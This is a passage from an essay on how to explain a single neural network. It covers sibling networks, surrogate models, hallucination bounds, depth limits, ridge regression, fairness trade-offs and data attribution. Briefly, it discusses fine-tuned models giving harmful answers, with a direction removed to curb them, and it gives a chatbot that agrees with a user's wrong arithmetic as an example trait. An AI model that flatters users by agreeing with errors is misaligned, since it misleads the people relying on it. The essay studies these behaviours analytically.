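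The experiments with different amounts of attention follow the same plan. The series runs from constant attention to ordinary attention, and the change from pizza to clock happens in between. This is the best use of sibling networks that I know of. We can learn from it why networks with little attention tend to learn the pizza, much as we learn what a drug does by comparing groups of patients in a clinical trial. We can't conclude from it that a particular network learned the pizza, because exceptions occur near the boundary and Liu and his colleagues found some networks that apparently mixed the two.

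### Replacing the model with a simpler one

A stand-in can also be built to imitate the target. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) discusses short lists of rules and small decision trees that approximate a complicated model's decisions. Páez calls them models of models. A decision tree that imitates a bank's algorithm describes the algorithm, whereas the Ising model describes magnets, as a detailed theory of magnetism does. Páez thinks such trees can help people without technical training understand how the algorithm works overall. He adds that they are possible only if the inputs mean something to people, such as income rather than a single pixel.

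Suppose a decision tree predicts 95 percent of the bank's decisions, and its first rule is to refuse anyone who earns less than 850 a week. The bank's algorithm might use postcodes, which correlate with income in this town, and never use income itself. The tree would still predict most decisions correctly, but the algorithm would again refuse an applicant who got a raise and stayed in her flat. She needs to know how the algorithm responds when only her income changes, and she can't infer that from the tree's high rate of agreement on past applicants.

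Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs use a closer kind of copy. Its researchers replace parts of a language model with transcoder features and trace how those features lead to an output in the replacement model. If the replacement and the original produce different next words, the graph can't explain the original's word. Even if they produce the same word, they may have reached it by different steps, and only an intervention on the original can show whether they did.

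Close agreement on average can hide errors on particular prompts. Ognev and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of each of their four models with their autoencoder's reconstruction. For comparison, they measured how much worse the models predicted text when the layer held only its average activations. The reconstruction avoided 95.7 percent of that decline. The remaining 4.3 percent is also an average, so it could be concentrated in the unusual prompts that an investigator cares about.

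An idealised replacement for a network can behave very differently from the original. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that failed to learn modular addition because their training data contained too many wrong answers. The researchers built such replacements from the wave patterns in these networks' weights. The best replacements got 95.8 percent of sums right, while the networks they were based on got only 0.4 percent.

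The waves in the idealised networks were also in the original weights, which suggests that training had already produced most of a working method. But the idealised networks explain almost nothing about what the originals did, because the originals gave wrong answers to nearly all the sums that the idealised networks got right. A replacement network can therefore mislead us about the original even when it is built from the original's own weights.

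### Moving a direction from one model to another

The evidence that a finding about one model applies to another is stronger if someone uses the finding to change the second model. Anna Soligo and colleagues did this in 2025 with language models that give harmful answers after *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. They took a direction associated with this misalignment from the activations of one fine-tuned model and removed it from those of others.

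A direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the activations. To remove it from the second model, the researcher measures how far that model's activations extend in that direction and subtracts that part while the model is running. She can use the same list for both models if they come from the same original, because fine-tuning usually leaves the coordinates roughly unchanged. If different laboratories trained the two models from scratch, the list would be meaningless in the second model.

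Suppose the second model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 test questions, but to only 5 after the researcher removes the direction borrowed from the first model. Because she intervened on the second model, she has learned how that model would behave if its activations were different. She could not have learned this from the same experiment on the first model. What she learned would be just as true if she had found the direction by chance.

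She needs a few controls before she concludes much. If removing other directions of similar strength has the same effect, she may only have damaged the model. The model should also still answer harmless questions well. Adding the direction to a model that behaves properly should make harmful answers more common, unless something else in the model prevents it. Even if all this works, she has shown only that the answers depend on the direction, not which training examples produced it or how the model gets from the direction to a harmful sentence.

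After the experiment, the other models are still needed for one question. If the same direction works in many of them, why did such different fine-tuning data lead to the same result? Studying one model can't answer this, because the question is about the whole group, like the question of why fluids and magnets share a critical exponent.

### Deciding between evidence and explanation

On the philosophical part of the dispute, I think the lesson of the two neural circuits also applies to networks. If we knew how the target model responds to every possible intervention, learning that a thousand similar models use the same procedure would not help us understand why the target outputs 11.

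A follower of Kitcher could say that the thousand siblings show that the target's method is no accident. That is worth knowing, but it concerns why the network has this method. The output of 11 depends on the method, regardless of how the network acquired it.

Researchers who want to rely on findings from other models could record how often those findings hold in new ones. They would first define a group of models, such as all fine-tuned versions of one original, and pick some at random. Before examining each model, they would write down what the earlier finding predicts for specific interventions. For at least one intervention, a rival account should predict a different result, as the clock and pizza accounts do when only a single circle is left. The researchers would then carry out the interventions and publish the failed predictions along with the successful ones.

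If the predictions came true in 95 of 100 models, a developer with a new model from the same group would have good reason to expect them to come true in hers. She would still be wrong about one model in twenty if she never checked. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the model is for, and a hospital should probably check more than a company that sells a game.

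## Whether results about a whole class explain one member

A finding that holds in 95 of 100 similar models may still fail in the one a developer is about to release. A theorem about every model of a certain kind must hold for her model if it is of that kind. Even then, it can be hard to say how much of the model's behaviour the theorem explains.

Trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s, are a simple example. They predict each word from only the two words before it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider how such a model would finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model uses only the words "out of", so it has to treat both sentences alike. If the two are equally common, no trigram model can get more than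 half of them right.

Suppose a trigram model produces the sentence "He was completely out of her mind." The theorem explains why the model couldn't get both sentences right. Which one it got wrong depends on how often "her" and "his" followed "out of" in its training text. Lange might call the theorem an explanation by constraint. Jansson and Saatsi would add that a model that used the previous eight words might have got both right.

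### Why a well-trained model invents birthdays

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their main theorem is about *base models*, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants. It connects how often a model produces errors with how well it would do in a quiz. Half of the statements in the quiz are valid ones from the text the model imitates, and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

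error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the imitated text that the model would accept and the share of its own output that it would accept. Here, *calibrated* means that δ is close to zero.

Take Mia, whose birthday the model has never seen. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, each gets 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the right one, which makes its quiz error rate 0.5. It would accept neither Mia's real date nor anything it produces itself, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

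error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the quiz. If the model accepts a false statement, it produces that statement with a probability above 1/E, so a model that accepts many errors also produces many. If it rejects a true statement, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/E. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects the same total probability as the text it imitates does. The true statements among them get at most V/E of this total, because each gets at most 1/E, and the rest goes to errors.

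A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the model is badly calibrated. It would accept all of its own output and none of the text that gives Mia's date, so δ is 1 and the guaranteed minimum error rate is below zero. Base models rarely end up like this, because whenever δ differs from zero, the model could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training optimizes for such improvements.

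For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many the model has never seen. Statisticians can estimate this from the facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The formal guarantee is weaker with less text. With δ at zero, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8 percent for a million training examples and 18 percent for a hundred million.

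The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real text to make errors more frequent. It doesn't assume that the model is a transformer or that it predicts one word at a time. It also shows what would change the error rate. The rate would be lower if fewer facts were rare in the training text, which fits the observation that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. It could also be lower if the model were less well calibrated.

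*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, contains a simpler version of the bound. It also mentions that any model which gives every possible string some probability will sometimes produce a false one. This fact is much more general and covers nearly all language models, but nobody could use it to work out how often a model errs or what would make it err less. Hitchcock and Woodward's preference for range of invariance over scope seems right for theorems too.

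Research on what any algorithm can do has still wider scope. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study algorithms that go on producing strings of a language forever. Earlier work counted such an algorithm as successful only if it eventually stopped making errors. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that algorithms can handle more collections of languages if they may keep making errors forever, even at a rate that shrinks to zero. An algorithm that erred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have such a rate, with 11 errors in its first 1,024 steps. The result concerns which collections of languages algorithms can handle, and it gives no error rate for any particular chatbot.

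None of this explains why DeepSeek-V3 output 3 July. The bound doesn't apply directly to DeepSeek-V3, because it is a chatbot with further training, which can worsen its calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates.

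"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a separate explanation of why chatbots still guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost nine, guessing would raise the expected score only when a model was more than 90 percent sure. The explanation of the pressure on developers is plausible, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how much that pressure contributed to one chatbot's three wrong dates.

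### Following a ball in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, and this limits what the model can compute before it answers.

A ball starts under cup 2 of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 5 and 3, then 3 and 1. The ball moves to 5, stays there, moves to 3 and ends up under 1. A network can track the ball in fewer steps by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps then take three rounds and 1,024 swaps take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

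There is probably no cleverer method that avoids this. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can do no more in one pass than a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit, whose gates count how many of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't follow the ball through lists of every length. If they are right, training can't produce a fixed-depth transformer that does this in one pass.

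A language model can get around this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each position becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model only has to apply one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers can solve problems of this kind if the number of steps they can write grows in proportion to the length of the input. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that included combining long series of rearrangements. Writing out the steps made the models much more accurate, especially those with few layers.

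This explanation meets Hitchcock and Woodward's standard more easily than the bound on hallucination does, because a researcher can vary the number of steps in one trained model without changing its weights. She can give it the same forty swaps twice, first asking for an immediate answer and then letting it write out the positions. As a control, she can have it write a row of dots of the same length. The dots should not lift the limit, because a dot, unlike a written position, does not carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

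She can also check whether the model uses what it writes. In the example with four swaps, she changes the position after the second swap from 5 to 4. The remaining swaps don't involve cup 4, so a model that relies on its written steps should now answer 4 instead of 1.

The theorem doesn't give the list length at which a particular model will fail, and it doesn't rule out that a big enough model could handle every list that fits in its prompt. If a model with dozens of layers loses track of the ball after four swaps, its depth is unlikely to be the reason.

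An error that written steps correct also may not come from limited depth. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But fixed-depth circuits of this kind can count easily. Kalai and colleagues point instead to the model's input, which arrives in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. The two models were also trained differently, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of spelling than testing V3 with and without it would.

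### The penalty that nobody set

Classical statistics warns against models that have more adjustable numbers than training examples, because they can fit the noise in the examples along with the pattern. Modern networks often have far more and still do well on new data. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, study this in *ridge regression*, a method simple enough to analyse exactly. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights that minimise

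average squared error on the training examples + λ × sum of the squared weights

The constant λ, called the *ridge*, is a penalty on large weights. It makes the fit less sensitive to noise.

Atanasov and colleagues show that the accidents of a finite training set act like an increase in the ridge. On average, the predictions come out as if someone had used unlimited data and a different ridge, κ. They call κ a renormalized ridge, after the renormalization methods of physics. For N equally strong features and P training examples, κ satisfies

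κ × (1 − (N/P)/(1 + κ)) = λ

If λ is zero, either κ is zero or 1 + κ equals N/P. Since κ can't be negative, it is zero when there are fewer features (N) than examples (P). When there are more, it is N/P − 1. A regression with 100 features and 50 examples therefore behaves as if it had a ridge of 1, even though λ is zero. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) describes the same effect for training examples that are not independent.

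The table applies their formulas to a regression with 100 features and no explicit ridge, where the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true pattern. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Training examples | Renormalized ridge κ | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 2.35 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 |

The error is highest when there are about as many examples as features. Hardly any choice of weights then fits the examples, and the few that fit have to use large weights to fit the noise. With only 50 examples, many choices fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. This rise and fall in error, called *double descent*, lets us predict how more data would affect a single regression. Its error would probably triple if its owner collected 40 more examples.

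An error of 0.75 is still poor. To predict well, an oversized regression also needs features of unequal strength, with most of the pattern in the strong ones. It learns the features whose strength is well above κ and learns little of those well below it. So even in this simple setting, an explanation of good generalization has to include the structure of the data as well as the model's size.

The formulas assume very large N and P and data that behave as if they came from a bell curve. They also assume that the features stay fixed while the model learns the weights. A deep network usually learns its features too, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their method probably fails when it does.

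Some networks come close to meeting the last assumption. In *lazy* training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a regression with fixed features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 30, the error fell but the weights hardly moved. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. A single setting can therefore determine whether the ridge formulas are a reasonable guide to a network.

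For a regression that does fit the assumptions, the theory applies to one case as well as to the average, because in very large problems nearly every random training set leads to almost the same error. A statistician can estimate the error on new data from her own training set by dividing the training error by the square of a number calculated from the features, the number of examples and λ. If that number is 0.5, a training error of 0.1 means an error of about 0.4 on new data. The theory explains her regression's overall performance, but if the regression predicts house prices, she would have to look at its weights to find out why it overvalued a particular house.

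### A trade-off that no redesign removes

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

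Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who don't reoffend, so its false alarm rate is 20 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who don't reoffend, so the rate is 5 percent.

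If a developer equalises the false alarms and the share of reoffenders caught in both groups, a flag will be less reliable in the second group. If she equalises the false alarms and the reliability instead, the program will catch a larger share of the reoffenders in one group than in the other. The same limit applies to a bigger model or one with more reasoning steps, unless its predictions are perfect. All three measures could match if the two groups reoffended at equal rates. The theorem explains why this program can't equalise all three, and the developer's choices explain which measure came out unequal. Neither explains why the program flagged one particular man.

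### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, including Atanasov, argued in April 2026 that results like the ridge formulas are early parts of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. They point out that researchers can record every weight and update during training, but training is still hard to understand because it is complex. They propose studying it the way physicists study gases. Physicists use the ideal gas law to describe pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules, and although they derive it for infinitely many particles, it works for the air in a tyre.

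They cite five kinds of progress:

- simplified networks whose training researchers can calculate exactly
- limits, such as infinitely wide layers, in which training becomes simpler
- simple laws that relate quantities such as a model's size and its error
- methods for separating the effects of training settings from the rest of the process
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks

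One of the exact calculations is for *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add. Under certain starting conditions, these networks learn the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later. If such a network learned to tell animals from plants before it learned to tell birds from fish, the theory's explanation is that the first distinction was stronger in the data. The theory also implies that the order would have been different if the second had been stronger. A theory of a whole class can therefore explain specific facts about how one network learned.

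Simon and colleagues aim for a theory of coarse statistics and average cases rather than a complete description of a network, which they compare to a map as large as the world. They expect interpretability research to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics to be its physics, with each supporting the other. Under that division, explaining why a chatbot refused one request would mostly be a task for interpretability.

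They reply to the objections that such a theory is impossible or unimportant, but admit some large gaps. Theories of lazy networks leave out feature learning and often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Researchers have solved various special cases of networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but they have no common framework for these networks.

Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), published three months later, takes a more cautious view of the same research. It treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. A theorem about lazy training may explain why very wide networks reach a solution without explaining how they learn features, and a scaling law may summarise results without supplying a mechanism. Zhao also notes that several incompatible idealizations can describe the same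 phenomenon. This seriously complicates explaining a single network, because the researcher has to know which idealization is true of it. Simon and colleagues could reply that physics also began with separate solvable cases. But their title is a prediction, and so far Zhao's description fits the field better.

### What would settle it for one model

Researchers can test whether the bound on hallucination helps to explain a particular wrong birthday. Suppose a base model generates a wrong date. A researcher first searches its training text for the right one. She then estimates δ by taking 1,000 samples of the training text and 1,000 of the model's output, and counting how many of each the model would accept. If the counts are 700 and 690, δ is about 0.01. Finally, she puts the right date in the prompt and asks again.

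If the date was missing from the training text, δ is small, and the model now answers correctly, then the bound gives a good account of why the model had to guess. If the date appeared in the training text fifty times, she needs a different explanation. In either case, she won't know why the model chose 3 July over 15 June. The choice may be partly due to chance, because the software usually picks at random among the more likely tokens.

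Researchers can test whether the depth limit explains one model's errors by giving it lists of increasing length. If it does, accuracy should fall as the lists get longer when the model has to answer immediately or writes only dots first, and fall much less when it writes out the positions. If dots help as much as positions do, limited depth did not cause this model's errors. For the ridge theory, researchers can measure how much a network's internal activations on the same inputs change during training. If they change a lot, the network has learned new features and the formulas may not apply to it.

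Experiments that change the program or the population would not settle the philosophical dispute about the fairness theorem, because both sides already agree on what would happen. They can make progress by stating exactly what they want to explain. Different rates of reoffending explain why a program that is equally reliable for two groups, and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, raises more false alarms in one of them. A defendant who asks why the program flagged him needs to know how its output would have changed if his record had been different.

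## What counts as the system being explained

Hitchcock and Woodward want an explanation to show how the very object in question would respond to changes. It is obvious which object that is for a plant, but not for the program that flagged the defendant. That program may run on computers in fifty courthouses, and its developer may patch a copy in a laboratory and retrain it next year on newer records. Whether a finding about the copy or the retrained version is about the same object depends on what kind of thing a program is.

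### A function or a process in a machine

Buijsman has two arguments for treating a machine-learning system as an abstract, mathematical object. One starts from how developers make such systems, which is by collecting inputs paired with outputs and using a mathematical procedure to fit a function to the pairs. He says people want an explanation of how that function behaves, and some explanation tools work on it directly. For example, one tool highlights the pixels of a photograph where a small change would alter the classifier's score most.

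His other argument is about software in general. If a courthouse computer overheats and displays the wrong risk score, we say the computer malfunctioned, and we call the score wrong because the program specifies a different one. So the program can't be identical to what happened in that computer. Since abstract objects don't cause anything, on this view it is strictly a mistake to say that a word in a prompt caused a chatbot's answer.

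Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend the causal view with the example of a program that assesses mammograms. They say that feeding an image into the program and carrying out each layer's operations are causal processes, that the signals between layers are causal interactions, and that together these lead to the output. Buijsman agrees that these processes happen on the chip, but denies that they are what we want to explain. Writers on mechanistic interpretability, such as Williams and colleagues and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, tend to talk as Erasmus and his colleagues do.

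The two views disagree about malfunctions. Suppose a stray electrical charge flips one digit in the memory of the computer running the target network, and the screen shows 13 for 40 + 30. On the causal view, the flipped digit explains the network's output. Buijsman would have to say that the network's output was still 11 and that the computer failed to compute it.

That is reasonable to say about a faulty computer, but harder to say about one that is working correctly, a case Buijsman doesn't discuss. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two kinds of chip may add up a layer's numbers in different orders. If two tokens have almost the same score, the same weights may then produce different words on the two chips, even though neither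 has malfunctioned. Either the abstract system includes an order of addition, in which case the chips run different systems, or it doesn't determine which word comes next.

### Interventions without causes

Although Buijsman gives up causes, he keeps interventions. He goes through the four conditions in Woodward's 2003 definition and replaces causing with making a difference. An intervention on X, such as an input or an activation, then has to meet these conditions, here in simplified form:

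1. It changes X.
2. It overrides whatever else normally determines X.
3. It makes a difference to the output only through X.
4. It is independent of anything that makes a difference to the output by another route.

Patching meets all four, including the last, because the researcher's choice of activation doesn't depend on the other activations in the run.

Buijsman still has to say why the output depends on the input and not the reverse, as does every theory that does without causes. Jansson and Saatsi answer that fixing the explanans must fix the explanandum but not the other way round. This answer is especially weak for software, because some tools calculate the closest input that would produce a desired output. For the applicant who earned 800 a week, such a tool may produce the claim that if the bank's algorithm had approved her loan, her income would have been 900. This is as definite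 as the claim that an income of 900 would have led to approval.

He finds the direction in the order of execution. The algorithm reads the income first and uses it to compute the decision. A technician who overwrote the decision during the run would not change the income. Similarly, the training data must exist before the training procedure can use them, and the procedure must produce a model before the model can process anything.

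This gives the right direction for single outputs, but it brings Buijsman closer to his opponents. He says we can rely on the direction of causation in actual runs on computers, which is the process Erasmus and his colleagues describe. He could reply that the instructions have an order even if nobody runs them, just as a recipe does even if nobody cooks it. The fairness theorem has no steps to execute, and Buijsman accepts that the direction of such explanations must come from somewhere else.

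### Is a copy another object?

A researcher who patches a chatbot usually works on a copy of its weights rather than on the computers that serve its users. Buijsman doesn't discuss copies, and the argument here is mine.

On his view, the laboratory and the company run the same abstract system, as two orchestras can play the same symphony, so a result about one is also a result about the other. Patching is harder to account for, because fixing one value in a function's tenth layer makes it a different function, just as adding a line to a graph makes it a different graph. If the system is the function, the patched run is a run of a different system.

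The causal view has the opposite difficulty. A machine remains the same machine when someone overwrites a value in its memory, just as a plant remains the same plant when watered. But the laboratory's machine is a different machine from the company's, so strictly speaking, the researcher learns an other-object counterfactual.

Both sides can fix this problem. Buijsman can say that the system is a set of instructions containing variables, and that a patch gives one variable a new value without changing the instructions. A defender of the causal view can say that the laboratory's machine is evidence about the company's. It is far better evidence than the neighbouring plant was, because the researcher can check that the two files match digit for digit and that both machines give the same outputs to the same prompts.

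The researcher should make those checks whichever view she holds. Companies sometimes round a model's weights to save memory, and the version people use then differs slightly from the one she patched.

### The same network with other training data

Retraining is a harder case because it changes the weights. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a battle, and someone attributes the error to a web page in the training data with the same wrong date. This explanation implies the model would have got the date right without the page. But a model trained without the page would have different weights, and Buijsman says other choices in training could have given us "a different ML system".

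He doesn't see this as an objection, because we can ask why training produced this function and not another. For example, facial recognition software was once much less accurate for people with dark skin. Computer scientists traced the gap to training data of mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative data narrowed it considerably.

Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement is stricter, but there is a way to meet it. A network starts with random weights, and every step of training changes them. We don't normally say that each step creates a new network. If the network is the thing that persists through these changes, its weights are like the plant's height, and we can ask how the same network would have turned out if it had been trained on other data.

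Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, turn this into a question that researchers can answer. They work on *data attribution*, which predicts how a model's behaviour would differ if its training data had been different. They distinguish predicting how "this specific model" would have behaved from predicting how a newly trained one would behave. To study the specific model, they fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. Their method works as follows:

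1. Give every training example an importance of 1 and train the model.
2. Choose one measurement, such as the model's error on a test question.
3. Go backwards through the training steps and calculate how a tiny increase in each example's importance would have changed that measurement.
4. To predict the effect of removing some examples, add up their values and reverse the sign.

If two examples have values of 0.03 and −0.01, removing both should change the error by about −0.02.

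Removing a training example means setting its importance to 0, which leaves its place in the training order empty. Every other example is still used at the same step, so this is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Deleting the example and reshuffling the rest would also change the order, which can itself affect the result.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their predictions by removing random sets of 1 percent of the training examples and retraining with the same random choices. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

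The test doesn't show that the method is equally accurate for a single web page, and the predictions got worse when more of the data was missing. The Gemma experiment covered only a late round of training on instructions, not the much larger body of text the model had learned from before. Each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by combining many test questions in one backward calculation and estimating the separate results.

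A researcher who has only the finished model can't repeat its training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes training it further instead, once on all the data and once without the example, and comparing the results. This experiment starts from the model in question, but it measures how sensitive the model is to the example now, which may differ from what the example contributed originally. A model that learned the wrong date long ago might hardly change whether or not it saw the web page again.

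### When only the seed changes

A *random seed* is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and changing only the random seed. All 100 models were between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accurate on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

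The training data can't explain why one of these models did better on the swapped sentences than another, because both had the same data. The data may still explain what the models have in common, and may also explain one model's mistakes if that model would have avoided them with other data and the same seed.

Most data attribution leaves the seed open and predicts an average over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of such a prediction into two parts:

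expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results across seeds

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second. Suppose someone retrains the model five times with different seeds, leaving out the web page, and the new models give the wrong date in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of attempts. The best single prediction is 30 percent, and it is typically off by about 14 percentage points.

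Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should predict how the data affect this spread of results. In one small experiment, removing a particular training example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run. Looking only for the largest average shift would have picked out a different example. *f-INE* (2025) also reports that an example's influence score varies from seed to seed, and proposes measuring influence by how easily one can tell training with the example from training without it.

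Findings of this kind are about a training procedure. If we had perfect predictions about many specific models, we could average them to predict perfectly what the procedure does on average, but as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, we can't work back from the average to a specific model. Suppose that removing the web page would make the wrong date 10 points less common on average, but 5 points more common with the seed that produced our model. The page then helps explain why the procedure tends to produce models that make this mistake, but not why our model makes it, since our model would have made it more often without the page. This is the strongest reason I can see to keep Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement for claims about training.

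Fixing the seed still doesn't fully specify the question. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple image classifier that has only one best set of weights, so different training runs should end in the same place. They calculated the influence of its training examples with high accuracy, but the rankings still disagreed because each was calculated for a different what-if question about the classifier. The rankings depended on whether they measured the model's error or its raw score for an answer, and on whether they removed an example or gave it more importance. The ranking after one further training step had almost nothing in common with the ranking for a model that had fully readjusted to the change.

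Some models affect their own later training data, as a program that learns from its users' reactions does. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one early example can then change which examples come later. Anyone explaining such a model therefore also has to choose whether to hold the later data fixed or let them change, and the answer will differ depending on that choice.

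### One answer, one trait, many models

What counts as the system also depends on what someone wants to explain. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that 7 × 8 is 54, and the chatbot agrees. A researcher can explain that answer by rerunning the same weights on the conversation, changing one word or one activation at a time.

If the chatbot agrees with most users who make mistakes, that is a lasting trait of the model. The researcher can find out what maintains the trait by intervening on the finished network. But to explain how the network acquired the trait, she needs to know how the network would have turned out with different training.

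Suppose chatbots from many companies share the trait. Saatsi and Pexton argue that explaining a regularity like this doesn't require interventions on any one object. Their main example is Kleiber's law, under which metabolic rate grows with the three-quarter power of mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses about 8 times as much energy.

They take their explanation of the exponent from a model by Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist. In the model, a branching network of vessels carries blood to every part of the body and ends in capillaries, which are the same size in all animals. Energy use is proportional to the number of capillaries. If one animal has 8 times as many as another, its vessels must be about twice as long to reach every part of a three-dimensional body, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The vessels at each level of branching also have 8 times the total cross-section,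 because this minimizes the energy needed to pump blood. Vessels twice as long with 8 times the total cross-section hold 16 times as much blood. Since the amount of blood is proportional to body mass, the animal is 16 times as heavy.

The same reasoning works for any number of dimensions d:

exponent = d / (d + 1)

In a flat animal, 4 times as many capillaries would need vessels twice as long, which would hold 8 times as much blood. The exponent would be 2/3, since 4 is the two-thirds power of 8. The model can therefore be used to answer a what-if question about the exponent. Saatsi and Pexton note that not all biologists accept the model, but their argument requires only that it would explain the law if it were correct.

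A single mouse has a mass and a metabolic rate, but the exponent relating the two appears only when biologists compare many species. Biologists also cannot make a mouse two-dimensional to see how the exponent would change. Saatsi and Pexton still think that explaining a single fact, such as the length of one pendulum, requires what-if information about causes.

Their other example is a collection of containers, each with the same amount of gas at 10 °C. The higher the pressure in a container, the smaller its volume. Some containers may be flexible, like balloons, which shrink if you raise the pressure on them. Others may be rigid, like steel cylinders, whose volume doesn't change if you raise the pressure in them. If an explanation had to describe such interventions, the gas law could explain the regularity only if none of the containers were rigid, which Saatsi and Pexton find hard to believe.

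Woodward could answer that pressure determines volume in the balloons and volume determines pressure in the cylinders, so we can explain the regularity by combining interventions on each kind of container. He has no such answer for Kleiber's law, because no intervention on one animal could change the exponent. Saatsi and Pexton say that we have weak or no intuitions about the direction of explanation when we are explaining a regularity. This is true of the gas but not of Kleiber's law, their main example, since the exponent surely doesn't explain why animals are three-dimensional.

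Like the exponent, the share of modular-addition networks that learn the pizza algorithm is a property that only a group of networks has. The kind of attention the networks use can explain that share even if nobody shows that any particular network would have learned the clock algorithm with a different kind of attention.

Saatsi and Pexton leave open how explaining a regularity is connected to explaining a single case that falls under it. For networks, a researcher can sometimes test the connection by experiment. If the target network learned the pizza algorithm with nearly constant attention, she can retrain it from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, but with fully adjustable attention. If it then learns the clock algorithm, the factor that explains the regularity also made the difference in the target.

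### What would settle it

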